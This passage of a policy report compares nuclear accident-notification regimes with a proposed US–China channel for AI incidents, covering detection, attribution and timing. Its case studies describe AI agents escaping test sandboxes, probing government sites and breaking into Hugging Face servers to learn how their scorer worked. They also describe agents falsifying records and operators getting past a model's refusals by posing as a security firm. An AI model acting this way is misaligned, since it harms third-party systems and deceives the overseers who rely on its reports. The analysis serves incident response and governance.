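The seat-belt objection is harder to answer. If China believes that uncertainty keeps American forces at a distance, any arrangement that reduces uncertainty weakens that protection. The objection may apply less to AI, because a line for discussing an escaped agent does not bring the agent closer to China. Beijing has agreed to an AI incident channel but has no nuclear equivalent, which suggests that it objects more to particular American military practices than to notification itself. This is hard to judge, because the channel has no published rules and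 China has not yet accepted a duty to notify.

### What kind of partner the duties suit

The later agreements are evidence against one possible criticism of the 1971 text, that it worked only between two superpowers of about equal strength. Countries of unequal strength signed shortened versions, as did neighbors who were fighting each other a few months after their first promise. None of these governments had to trust the other very much.

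The parties also adapted the duties to their own circumstances. Pakistan and India wanted rules about fallout because they share a border, and France left out warning systems that it did not have. The United States and China could do the same for AI. They would have little use for a clause about flight paths, but might want one about copies of a program that remain on other people's computers.

Each of these governments owned the weapons covered by its promises, kept them under military command and could order an officer to notify the other side. Britain came closest to an exception at Greenham Common, but the missile there also belonged to a government. Most advanced AI models belong to companies. The spread of the agreements from the Soviet Union to France, Britain, India and Pakistan is therefore good evidence that rivals can accept a duty to notify, but not evidence about whether a government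 can carry out that duty for things it does not own.

### Two governments or more

The nuclear agreements stayed bilateral because an accident, such as a Soviet missile heading for Paris, mattered most to the two governments that might go to war over it. An AI accident may affect a country that has no part in the US–China rivalry, as when AI agents probed Australian and Canadian sites. A US–China channel would not have helped Australia or Canada.

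Britain, France and Australia could each sign separate agreements with the United States and China, as France and Britain did with the Soviet Union. This is the easiest approach politically, because each pair can decide how much to share. But five governments would need ten agreements to cover every pair, and ten governments would need forty-five, each with its own definition of an incident.

The other nuclear precedent is a treaty open to all states, the convention on early notification that governments adopted under the International Atomic Energy Agency after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A country where a reactor accident may send radioactive material across a border has to tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the agency. Because the duty depends on who may be harmed, a small country without nuclear weapons has the same right to a warning as a large one. Britain and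 the Soviet Union still added a bilateral version for nuclear facilities in 1990, according to FCDO's *Agreement on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1990), so the two forms can coexist.

A wider AI channel would have drawbacks for both leading countries. China would assume that a notice to Britain, Australia or the United States reached all three, because Britain and Australia share intelligence closely with the United States. Washington would worry about leaks, since each additional reader makes a warning about a dangerous flaw riskier. More members would also slow the negotiation.

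It seems better to divide notification by type of incident. If an agent's behavior could be mistaken for an attack by one government on the other, Washington and Beijing should notify each other directly and keep the notice between them, as the 1971 parties did. If the main problem is damage to a third country's systems, the government whose company is responsible should notify that country directly, with whatever technical details its network staff need. The two governments could write this second duty into the rules of their own channel without inviting anyone to join it. France or Australia would then receive warnings from both governments, though they could not demand them, which is a weakness for countries that build fewer models but run many websites.

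## Whether a concealed AI incident could be detected from outside

The 1971 agreement does not provide for inspections, but each government had its own means of detecting the other's failures. American satellites had monitored for above-ground nuclear explosions since 1963, seismic stations could detect underground ones from thousands of kilometers away, and radars tracked missiles in flight. If a government had concealed a stray missile, the other side would probably have seen it and demanded an explanation. A false report was just as risky. If Moscow had reported one accidental launch when American radars had tracked twelve, Washington would have known within minutes that the report was false.

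Some nuclear accidents, such as the theft of a warhead or a fire in a bomb store, would have escaped these instruments, but they were less likely to look like an attack. AI incidents are often much easier to miss. Two Soviet accidents that the 1971 agreement did not cover help to show how much depends on detection.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, because maintenance workers had not replaced a filter in a vent. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have invited accusations of breaking it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region.

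Six months later, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés published the first public report of a germ accident, with thousands of deaths. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They had had this evidence since the accident but had not known that it mattered.

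Even then, the United States could not prove its case. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was skeptical. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Moscow kept foreign investigators out of the city. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States to support the meat story, and Meselson found their account plausible.

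The denials lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, told President George H. W. Bush that the accident had happened at a biological warfare installation. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992 he said publicly that the KGB had privately admitted that "our military development was the cause", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Meselson's team could now visit the city and plot where the victims had been. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

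American intelligence had been broadly right since 1980, but a suspicion that a government can plausibly deny does much less damage than proof. Moscow's silence did cause it some trouble. The Reagan administration repeatedly cited Sverdlovsk as evidence of treaty violations, and Soviet leaders were still debating the cover-up of their wider germ weapons program in the last years of the Cold War, according to Hoffman (2010). But they never had to respond to a foreign laboratory's results, because the spores had landed inside the Soviet Union.

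### The cloud from Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The first radioactive cloud reached Sweden the next day, and radiation readings began to rise at some automatic stations, though apparently nobody noticed until the morning of 28 April. That morning, workers who had crossed open ground set off the radiation alarms at the gate as they left the Forsmark nuclear plant. The plant evacuated non-essential staff but found nothing abnormal inside its reactor buildings.

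The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Swedish agencies narrowed the search in about three hours. The institute heard about the alarm at around 10 a.m. Another Swedish site some 200 kilometers down the coast soon reported high readings, and Finland and Denmark confirmed high readings too. The defense research institute ran a network of air samplers built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its staff analyzed a sample from Stockholm, and the proportions of radioactive substances in it showed that a reactor accident had occurred somewhere. Weather data traced the air back to the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

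Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 9 p.m. a newscaster on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor. The White House said the Soviets had apparently not notified the United States through diplomatic channels (UPI, 1986).

Chernobyl was harder to conceal than Sverdlovsk because the cloud crossed borders, several countries could measure it independently, and its contents identified the kind of accident. Sweden also already had instruments that could detect it, which it had built for a different purpose.

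### The Convention on Early Notification

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. A state must give notice even before radioactive material escapes if a release is likely and may cross a border. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires the responsible state to "forthwith notify" the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location.

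The state must then provide the details "promptly", including the "assumed or established" cause, so it can't hold them back until its investigators have finished. Each state must also keep a contact point available at all times.

The convention covers accidents at the facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control, so a government must give notice of an accident at a privately owned reactor. A similar clause would be worth including in an AI agreement because it would make Washington responsible for telling Beijing about an accident at an American AI company, even if the government had no part in it.

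The convention does not provide for inspections either. It allows states to take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. As with the 1971 agreement, the main pressure to comply is the likelihood that neighbors will find out. The convention's list of facilities does not include weapons laboratories, and reporting accidents outside its scope is optional.

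### When a government gains by reporting

A government that knows about an accident can weigh the cost of reporting against the risk of silence. In a simple version of the decision, it reports if

C − B < p × K

Here C is the harm from reporting, such as embarrassment and revealed secrets. B is the benefit of a joint response, p is the chance that the other side finds out anyway, and K is the harm from exposure. The left side is the net harm from reporting, and the right side is the expected harm from staying silent.

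Suppose, purely for illustration, that C = 10, B = 2 and K = 40. Reporting then brings a net loss of 8, and the break-even value of p is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. A government that puts the chance of exposure above one in five does better to report. For a missile flying toward the other country, p is close to 1, so the expected loss from silence is about 40 and the decision is easy.

For Sverdlovsk, C might be 38 instead of 10 because the accident pointed to a treaty violation. Under the same rule, that raises the break-even p to 0.9. If Moscow also expected to be able to deny everything after an accusation, K would be lower. At K = 30, the break-even p is 1.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a government following the rule would never report.

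The rule also suggests that lowering C could produce more notices, even without better detection. If the recipient promised to keep notices confidential and not to use them in claims for damages, C might fall from 10 to 5. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even p would drop from 0.2 to 0.075. Such a promise may be easier to arrange than a large improvement in either side's ability to detect AI accidents.

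The rule leaves out a good deal:

- The danger of a mistaken reprisal, which is the reason the 1971 agreement exists. Suppose a war would cost 10,000 on the same scale, and silence adds one chance in a thousand of starting one. That adds 10 to the cost of silence, which is enough on its own to justify a report.
- Harm to people abroad. B counts only what the reporting government gains, so a hospital in the other country that could have repaired its systems has no weight.
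- The interests of the people deciding. A minister may care more about keeping his job than about costs that his successors will bear.
- Later dealings. A government that has reported its accidents honestly may find it easier to convince others when it denies something.

The rule also assumes that the government knows about the accident, which with AI it may not.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

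The table lists the main AI incidents of 2026 in which agents reached systems or people outside their task. The delay is the time from the incident to its first disclosure to the public or the relevant authorities.

| Date of incident | Incident | Who first noticed | Delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outsider's system during a test | Developer, in August | About eight months |
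| April | Earliest of three breaches by Claude models | Developer, in July | About three months |
| 17 June | OpenAI's agents, probably, probe a US Department of Education site | Outside researchers at Transluce | 100 days |
| June | OpenAI's agents probe an Australian government site | Developer, in August | Roughly three months |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Victim | Three days, and five more until OpenAI said that the agents were its own |
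| July | Claude Mythos 5 reaches the live internet in British tests | Outside evaluator | Under five weeks |
| July | A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | Developer | About two months |

Developers noticed four of the seven incidents first, by going through their own records, which they had little external pressure to do before the attack on Hugging Face. British evaluators, who were running the model themselves, noticed another. Only two incidents, Hugging Face and the Department of Education, came to light through someone with no access to the agents. Journalists were not the first to notice any of the seven.

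The table cannot be used to estimate p, because it omits incidents that nobody has disclosed. A larger count by the security company Manifold, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, has the same problem. Manifold collected 59 publicly reported cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies gave the full root cause in 24 percent of cases and the exact model and version in only 12 percent. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 70-day median is more likely to understate the usual delay than to exaggerate it, because the count leaves out the incidents that stay hidden longest.

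In December 2025, experts at a meeting in London concluded that AI incidents surfaced mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. They were considering a much wider range of harm than covert intrusions, including chatbots implicated in teenage suicides. Families and reporters can see what happened in those cases, but not when an AI agent secretly gains access to a server.

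### Logs, victims and satellites

A website's logs usually record when each request arrived, which address it came from and what it asked for. They are the nearest equivalent to the Swedish monitoring stations and have the same weakness, that a record is useless until somebody looks at it. Old logs exposed the June probe of the Department of Education, so a government tempted to hide an incident must consider that it could be exposed months later as well as in the first few days.

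Organizations delete logs to save money, and an intruder with enough access can alter them. But a government can improve its own logs without a rival's permission. If Beijing required its hospitals, ministries and power companies to keep logs for a year, Washington would have to assume a higher p for every accident involving American agents. This would cost little compared with a network of radars.

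Victims notice damage more readily than quieter activity. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) relays an account by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, of an attack on one of his customers. He said AI agents stole data and encrypted the company's entire file system within 14 minutes, and the company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems produced errors and restarted. Nobody has independently verified this. If it is right, even very destructive attacks can go unnoticed for hours, and victims may never notice an agent that only copies files.

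A victim may also keep quiet to avoid losing customers. Someone who notices the damage may not know that an AI model caused it. For example, the Python registry had removed a harmful package before Anthropic traced it to Mythos 5.

Collecting reports from many kinds of witness helps fill gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff often added details to reports others had already made. For AI, the equivalent witnesses would include cloud companies, software registries and security firms as well as victims.

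Satellites are much less useful, because they can observe a data center but not what a model does there. At Compound 19, the response to the accident was visible from above because soldiers had closed roads and sent in trucks. When an agent escapes, staff respond mostly by canceling passwords on their computers. A data center might cool down if the company stopped a training run, but it would also cool down during maintenance.

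Monitoring equipment inside the data centers could record more, such as which programs ran and when. But the other government would have to agree to it, and if both governments accepted such equipment, they would be going far beyond the 1971 agreement.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can see failures that leave no trace outside. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works within a developer and has access to its models and records. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The British tests suggest how much close observation can reveal. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reported that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

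But an evaluator at an American company would presumably report to the company, and perhaps to Washington. This makes the American government more likely to know about an accident but does not directly raise p, the chance that Beijing finds out. To raise it directly, the evaluators would have to publish their findings, or both governments would have to accept evaluators whom neither controls. Publication is more realistic, though a company could limit it in the evaluators' contract.

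Whistleblowers raise p more directly. The first reports of Sverdlovsk came through émigrés and greatly exaggerated the number of deaths, but American analysts learned from them where and when to look. A leak from an AI company might similarly let a foreign government's network staff narrow the search of their logs to a particular week.

The Future Society recommends protected channels for employees who want to report dangers, and laws voiding secrecy agreements when companies use them to prevent reports to the authorities. These protections cover reports to the employee's own government. Someone who told a foreign government directly might be prosecuted for espionage in either country, though a newspaper story would reach that government anyway.

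A leak is probably more likely in the United States than in China, where the state controls the press and an employee would risk more by speaking. Under the decision rule, this gives the United States more reason to report than China has. Critics could therefore fairly call a notification duty one-sided. But if American accidents are likely to become public anyway, a promise to report them concedes less than it seems to.

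### Failures that stay inside the building

One reply is that many hidden incidents do not matter between governments. If an agent misbehaves in a closed test and never reaches an outside system, the other government sees nothing it could misread. Neither the 1971 agreement nor the 1986 convention would require notice of such a failure.

The reply is right about misreading, but a contained failure can warn of a worse one. The Soviet nuclear industry had several such warnings before Chernobyl. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which are meant to shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power in some conditions. The fault probably helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor three years later, according to a review by advisers to the IAEA. An accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the design,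 but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why.

AI developers are in a similar position because they use similar methods, and sometimes the same testing companies. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find three breaches it had missed. If an American developer discovered that an agent had switched off its monitor in a closed test, a Chinese laboratory with a similar monitor would want to know. Washington would also have a selfish reason to tell the laboratory, since an agent that escaped from there might end up in American networks.

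For a contained failure, p, the chance of exposure, is close to zero. The decision to report then depends on whether the benefit of reporting (B) is larger than the harm to the government from reporting (C), and a government that has to admit a failure by name will usually decide that it isn't. C therefore has to come down. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer information. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. The Future Society likewise favors mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses.

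Any regular exchange of technical summaries between the United States and China could include contained failures, without naming the company or the model. If that lowered C to 1 while B stayed at 2, a government would gain by sharing even if nobody outside could have detected the failure.

Sharing would not guarantee that anyone acted on the information. After the fault was discovered at Ignalina, the chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would correct it. He made no changes, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. In an exchange between rivals, each government would also benefit from the other's summaries whether or not it sent honest ones. Neither could check whether the other was being honest, and a government that suspected the other of holding back would probably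 soon stop sending anything useful.

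## Deciding whose AI system caused an incident

The 1971 agreement, in the U.S. Department of State's text, gives the duty to render a weapon harmless to "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved". There was rarely any doubt who that was. Only five governments had nuclear weapons in 1971, each kept count of its own, and radar operators could trace a missile's path back toward its launch site. The US Navy's reporting code word, NUCFLASH, covered only a possible detonation "by U.S. forces", so any officer with reason to use it already knew whose weapon it was.

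A company that finds an AI agent in its network may know what the agent did but not who owns it.

### The 1985 understanding on unknown groups

The closest nuclear parallel was a terrorist bomb, which would have belonged to neither government. In May 1983 President Reagan accepted a Pentagon proposal for an agreement "among the world's nations" to consult after a nuclear incident involving a terrorist group, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984). A group of senators wanted to go further and proposed centers in Washington and Moscow that would stay in contact during nuclear threats by third parties and voluntarily share information about groups trying to obtain a bomb. The administration preferred to wait. The Pentagon had worried that such centers would give Moscow opportunities for espionage and disinformation.

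In June 1985 the two governments settled for something smaller. They signed two "common understandings" in Geneva, one on the 1971 agreement and one on the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. The ABM text, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), covers air defense radars at missile test ranges, not accidents. Arms control histories usually say the other clarified that the 1971 duties to notify and consult also apply when an unknown or unauthorized group, such as terrorists, is responsible for a nuclear incident.

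An American official said the understandings "break no new ground". That is plausible, because Article 2, read literally, already covered bombs that belonged to neither side. The clarification was still useful, since a government that learned of a terrorist bomb could not argue that it had nothing to report because the bomb was not its own, and it did not have to identify the terrorists before sending a message. Only the duty to render the weapon harmless depended on ownership, so neither government would have had that duty for a terrorist bomb.

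### Five questions about one incident

Asking whose AI system caused an incident combines five questions, and each depends on different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that helps | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | The developer's records, or the style of the agent's text and code | Models from different developers can write alike, and anyone can alter a published one |
| Who ran it? | Accounts, payments and the instructions the agent received | Stolen accounts and keys |
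| Where did it run? | Network addresses | Agents can pass their traffic through other people's machines |
| Who ordered what it did? | The instructions and the choice of targets | The agent may have gone beyond its instructions |
| Which state answers for it? | The other four answers, together with the law | The developer's nationality |

For a missile, one fact was usually enough to answer all five questions. A Minuteman launched from Montana was American, its crew was American, and the United States was responsible for it even if the crew had acted without orders. With AI, the answers can point to different countries.

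### When a state answers for a company

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the tests in 2001, and courts treat most of them as binding custom. The acts of a state's own agencies count as acts of the state, even when officials exceed their instructions. A private company's acts count only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own.

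The test of control for attributing private conduct to a state is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because nobody had shown that Washington controlled the operations in which they happened. By that standard, a Pentagon contract with OpenAI would not make everything OpenAI's agents do the conduct of the American state. Nor could Washington hold Beijing responsible for a Chinese laboratory's accident merely because the state funded the laboratory.

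This produces an odd contrast between two incidents in 2026. Anthropic's models entered real systems during the company's own tests, and because a private company was running them, the intrusions were not acts of the United States. Claude Mythos 5 reached the live internet in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Britain would probably answer for any unlawful harm from those tests, although the model was American and nobody in the British government had intended it.

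A state also has some duty to stop others from using its territory to harm its neighbors. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. The Corfu Channel case is a more useful precedent for notification. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

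Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. But they made this a voluntary norm, and some governments, including the US government, doubt that a binding rule exists. The experts also warned that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government.

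The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel case depends on what a government knows, which makes it awkward to apply to AI. A government that never asks its companies about accidents will know little and can truthfully say so. If it requires them to report accidents, it will learn about dangers to other countries and may have to warn those countries. A government that cared only about its legal exposure might prefer not to know. A clause like the one on private reactors in the 1986 nuclear accident convention would reduce the advantage of not knowing.

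### How two companies solved the Hugging Face case

The attack on Hugging Face shows what attribution requires when the AI system's owner and the victim both cooperate. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal storage service called Artifactory. On 8 July, some of them began using a flaw in that service to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report.

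Agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their exercises. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own files, including passwords, when they processed it. By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code.

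METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Many had received impossible exercises. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents recognized that it was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

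Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but that it did not know which model powered the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had already reported the attack to the police. It knew in detail what the attacker had done because it could reconstruct more than 17,000 events from its own records.

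OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym test. The alarm concerned later intrusions by agents into OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if its agents had not also broken into its own systems.

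On 20 July three pieces of evidence came together:

- Stolen passwords and keys. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.
- The outside account. Hugging Face had come across the same account in its own investigation.
- A computer's name. OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared by name in Hugging Face's evidence.

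No single piece of evidence was conclusive. The agents had found some of their keys in public places, where another hacker could also have found them, and an attacker who wanted to implicate OpenAI could have planted the server's name. Together, the evidence was much stronger, because an impostor would also have needed to know about an obscure storage account. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

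OpenAI could have known earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They closed that route, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response".

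The independent evidence has limits too. Wijk and colleagues examined what the agents did from about 7 to 13 July, not how OpenAI identified them. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and they relied on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. This is a reason not to accept a developer's logs as the only proof, though it does not undermine the finding that the agents were OpenAI's, which rests partly on Hugging Face's evidence.

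Hugging Face would have had trouble finding the agents' owner from network traffic alone. The agents had reached Hugging Face through a program that another firm's customer was running on rented computers, and had sent some requests through a public screenshot service. A less careful victim might have accused the owners of those machines, or taken the name of OpenAI's server as proof of a deliberate American attack.

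### GTG-1002: one country's model, another's operators

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators had used Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defenses.

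Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. The operators' instructions were the most important evidence, and Anthropic could read them, whereas in the Hugging Face case nobody gave the order.

A rule copied directly from Article 2 would have worked badly. "The Party whose AI system is involved" seems to mean the United States, where Anthropic built and ran the model, so Washington would have had to explain to Beijing an operation that, if Anthropic was right, Beijing had sponsored. In that case, China would have been responsible for the spying because the operators were acting on its instructions. The American side had only the power to stop the operation, which Anthropic used by closing the accounts. Anthropic also warned the targets and worked with the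 authorities.

The victims could not have worked out alone who was responsible. Someone who recognized Claude in an intruder's code might have suspected an American agency. Anthropic had access to the intruders' accounts and instructions, and it needed about ten days after noticing the activity in September to map the operation. But it published few technical details, and outside researchers complained that they could not check its claims. China denied involvement. A neutral government had to decide whether to believe a company that came from one of China's rivals and had an interest in showing that it had caught the spies.

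The case also shows why intent can matter more than the model's origin. Notifying Beijing about GTG-1002 would have been an accusation rather than a reassurance, and would have alerted the operators that Anthropic had discovered them.

### A Chinese open-weight model that someone else has altered

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. It announced the change and gave the model a new name, which made clear whose version it was.

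Suppose a criminal group in a third country takes a Chinese model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests and to break into hospital systems, and uses it to attack hospitals in the United States. The group would hide that it had modified the model. Investigators might find model files on a seized server, or notice that the agent writes like the original model. American newspapers would then report that a Chinese AI had attacked hospitals. The original model would be Chinese, but the reports would mislead readers about who modified it and who carried out the attack.

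The Chinese developer would have no accounts or logs to search, because the model never ran on its computers. Under the usual rules the attack would not be China's act, because publishing a model is not directing an attack. The state where the criminals worked might be responsible if it knew about them and did nothing. If Beijing knew before the release that the model was dangerous, someone could argue that it also failed in a duty to prevent harm. No court seems to have ruled on such a claim, and Washington might hesitate to press it, since American companies publish models too.

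A state hacking unit could disguise itself by using a rival's published model. This would be much easier than imitating the rival's own hacking tools, and either side could do it to the other. So when a model is public, its use in an attack is weak evidence of who the attacker is.

In this case the victim would learn of the incident long before the developer's government did, so requiring the owner to give notice would produce none. The 1985 pattern, in which a government reports what it knows about an incident that belongs to neither side, works better. Washington could send Beijing the evidence it used to identify the model. The Chinese developer might then explain the original model's weaknesses, which would help the hospitals defend themselves.

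### Waiting until the owner is known

One design for the US–China channel would require notice only after a government had established whose system was involved. This would reduce the risk of a mistaken accusation, which can do lasting harm and is hard to withdraw. It would also reduce the risk of unlawful countermeasures, because a state may legally take countermeasures, such as suspending its own obligations, only against the state that is actually responsible.

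Waiting to establish whose system caused an incident delays notification and often prevents it. OpenAI took until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to identify its agents, even with the victim's cooperation. In the case of the altered Chinese model, the question might never be settled. A government that found the truth embarrassing could keep investigating indefinitely, and the other side could not prove bad faith.

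The rule would also exclude the "unexplained" incidents that the 1971 text covers, so each side would stay silent while the other was still guessing what happened. India and Pakistan accepted a similar weakness in their 2007 agreement, although each at least knew which missiles were its own.

### Giving notice without saying whose system it was

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead propose a provisional design that would carry factual, technical information about incidents and would be "not a venue for attribution". Incidents clearly caused by the other state would be handled elsewhere.

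A notice is easier to send early if it does not have to say whose AI system caused the incident. The sender need not admit fault or accuse anyone, and officials need not wait for intelligence agencies to agree. Such a notice also suits the technical staff who would read it, since a network engineer can block a harmful file without knowing who wrote it.

Another possible benefit is that the channel would stay out of political quarrels, but the evidence for this is mixed. The US–Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have also handled messages about cyber incidents since 2013. On 31 October 2016, Washington used that link to demand that Moscow stop interfering in the American presidential election. The two governments kept exchanging missile notices afterwards, so one accusation did not ruin the link. But by then it had carried routine traffic for almost thirty years, and the new US–China channel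 has carried none.

Notices without attribution would lose much of the reassurance that the 1971 duties offered. When one government finds the other country's AI agent in a power company's network, it first wants to know whether the other government sent the agent, and it would not learn this from a technical description. Omitting attribution would also let a government present its own accident as something it had merely observed, so the victim would not know whom to ask to shut the agent down.

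The boundary is also hard to apply. For the first few days, GTG-1002 would have looked like misuse by unknown customers, which belongs in the channel. Once Anthropic concluded that China was behind it, the incident would have belonged elsewhere. If Washington then stopped sending updates, Beijing could infer that it was under suspicion. Incidents that leave the channel this way are also the most likely to lead to retaliation.

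### Asking each side to search its own records

The two designs could be combined. A government could send the first notice without saying whose system caused the incident, and the government receiving it could have a duty to ask its own AI companies whether the system might be theirs. It would reply "yes", "unable to say", or "not found so far" with a list of the records searched. Because "not found so far" is not a denial, the government could correct it later without having lied.

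The Hugging Face case suggests that the first notice should contain identifying details from the attack. Two stolen credentials, one storage account and one computer's name were enough to connect the two investigations within a day. A ministry would not want to send a rival the stolen passwords themselves, but it could send fingerprints of them, like those for sealed test notices. The other side's companies could then look for matches in everything their agents had collected. This works for long, random keys, but a short password would be easy to guess from its fingerprint.

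Such a search can identify a system's owner only if the owner wants to know the truth. A government that had ordered an attack would reply "not found", and both sides might honestly give the same reply if the system was an altered open-weight model. A negative reply is therefore weak evidence of innocence. A positive reply is valuable because a government has little reason to claim an attack it could have left unexplained, unless it wants to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

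Answering "yes" should not, in general, make a government legally responsible, though governments may fear that it does. The law distinguishes between acknowledging a fact and adopting an act as one's own. Iran adopted the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran when its leaders endorsed the students who had carried it out. A message saying that an American company's agent had entered a Chinese network, and that the company had stopped it, is not an endorsement of the intrusion. The channel's rules could state that no notice or reply counts as an admission of state responsibility, which would leave any claim for damages to a separate process.

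## How fast a notice must travel

The 1971 agreement requires notice "immediately" but does not specify a number of minutes. In practice, the limits were how long a missile took to land and how long a message took to reach a reader.

### What "immediately" meant in 1971

The Pentagon later estimated that a short hot line message took up to five minutes to send and about ten to translate, or about half of a land-based missile's half-hour flight. Both sides would have had to do everything else in the remaining fifteen minutes. Officers on the launching side had to discover the mistake, draft the message and get the president's approval. Leaders on the other side had to read it, decide whether to believe it and tell their forces to hold fire. They had no time to ask a question, because the question and the answer would each have taken about fifteen minutes more.

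A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could have landed before the translator finished, a problem that the 1976 codes presumably eased.

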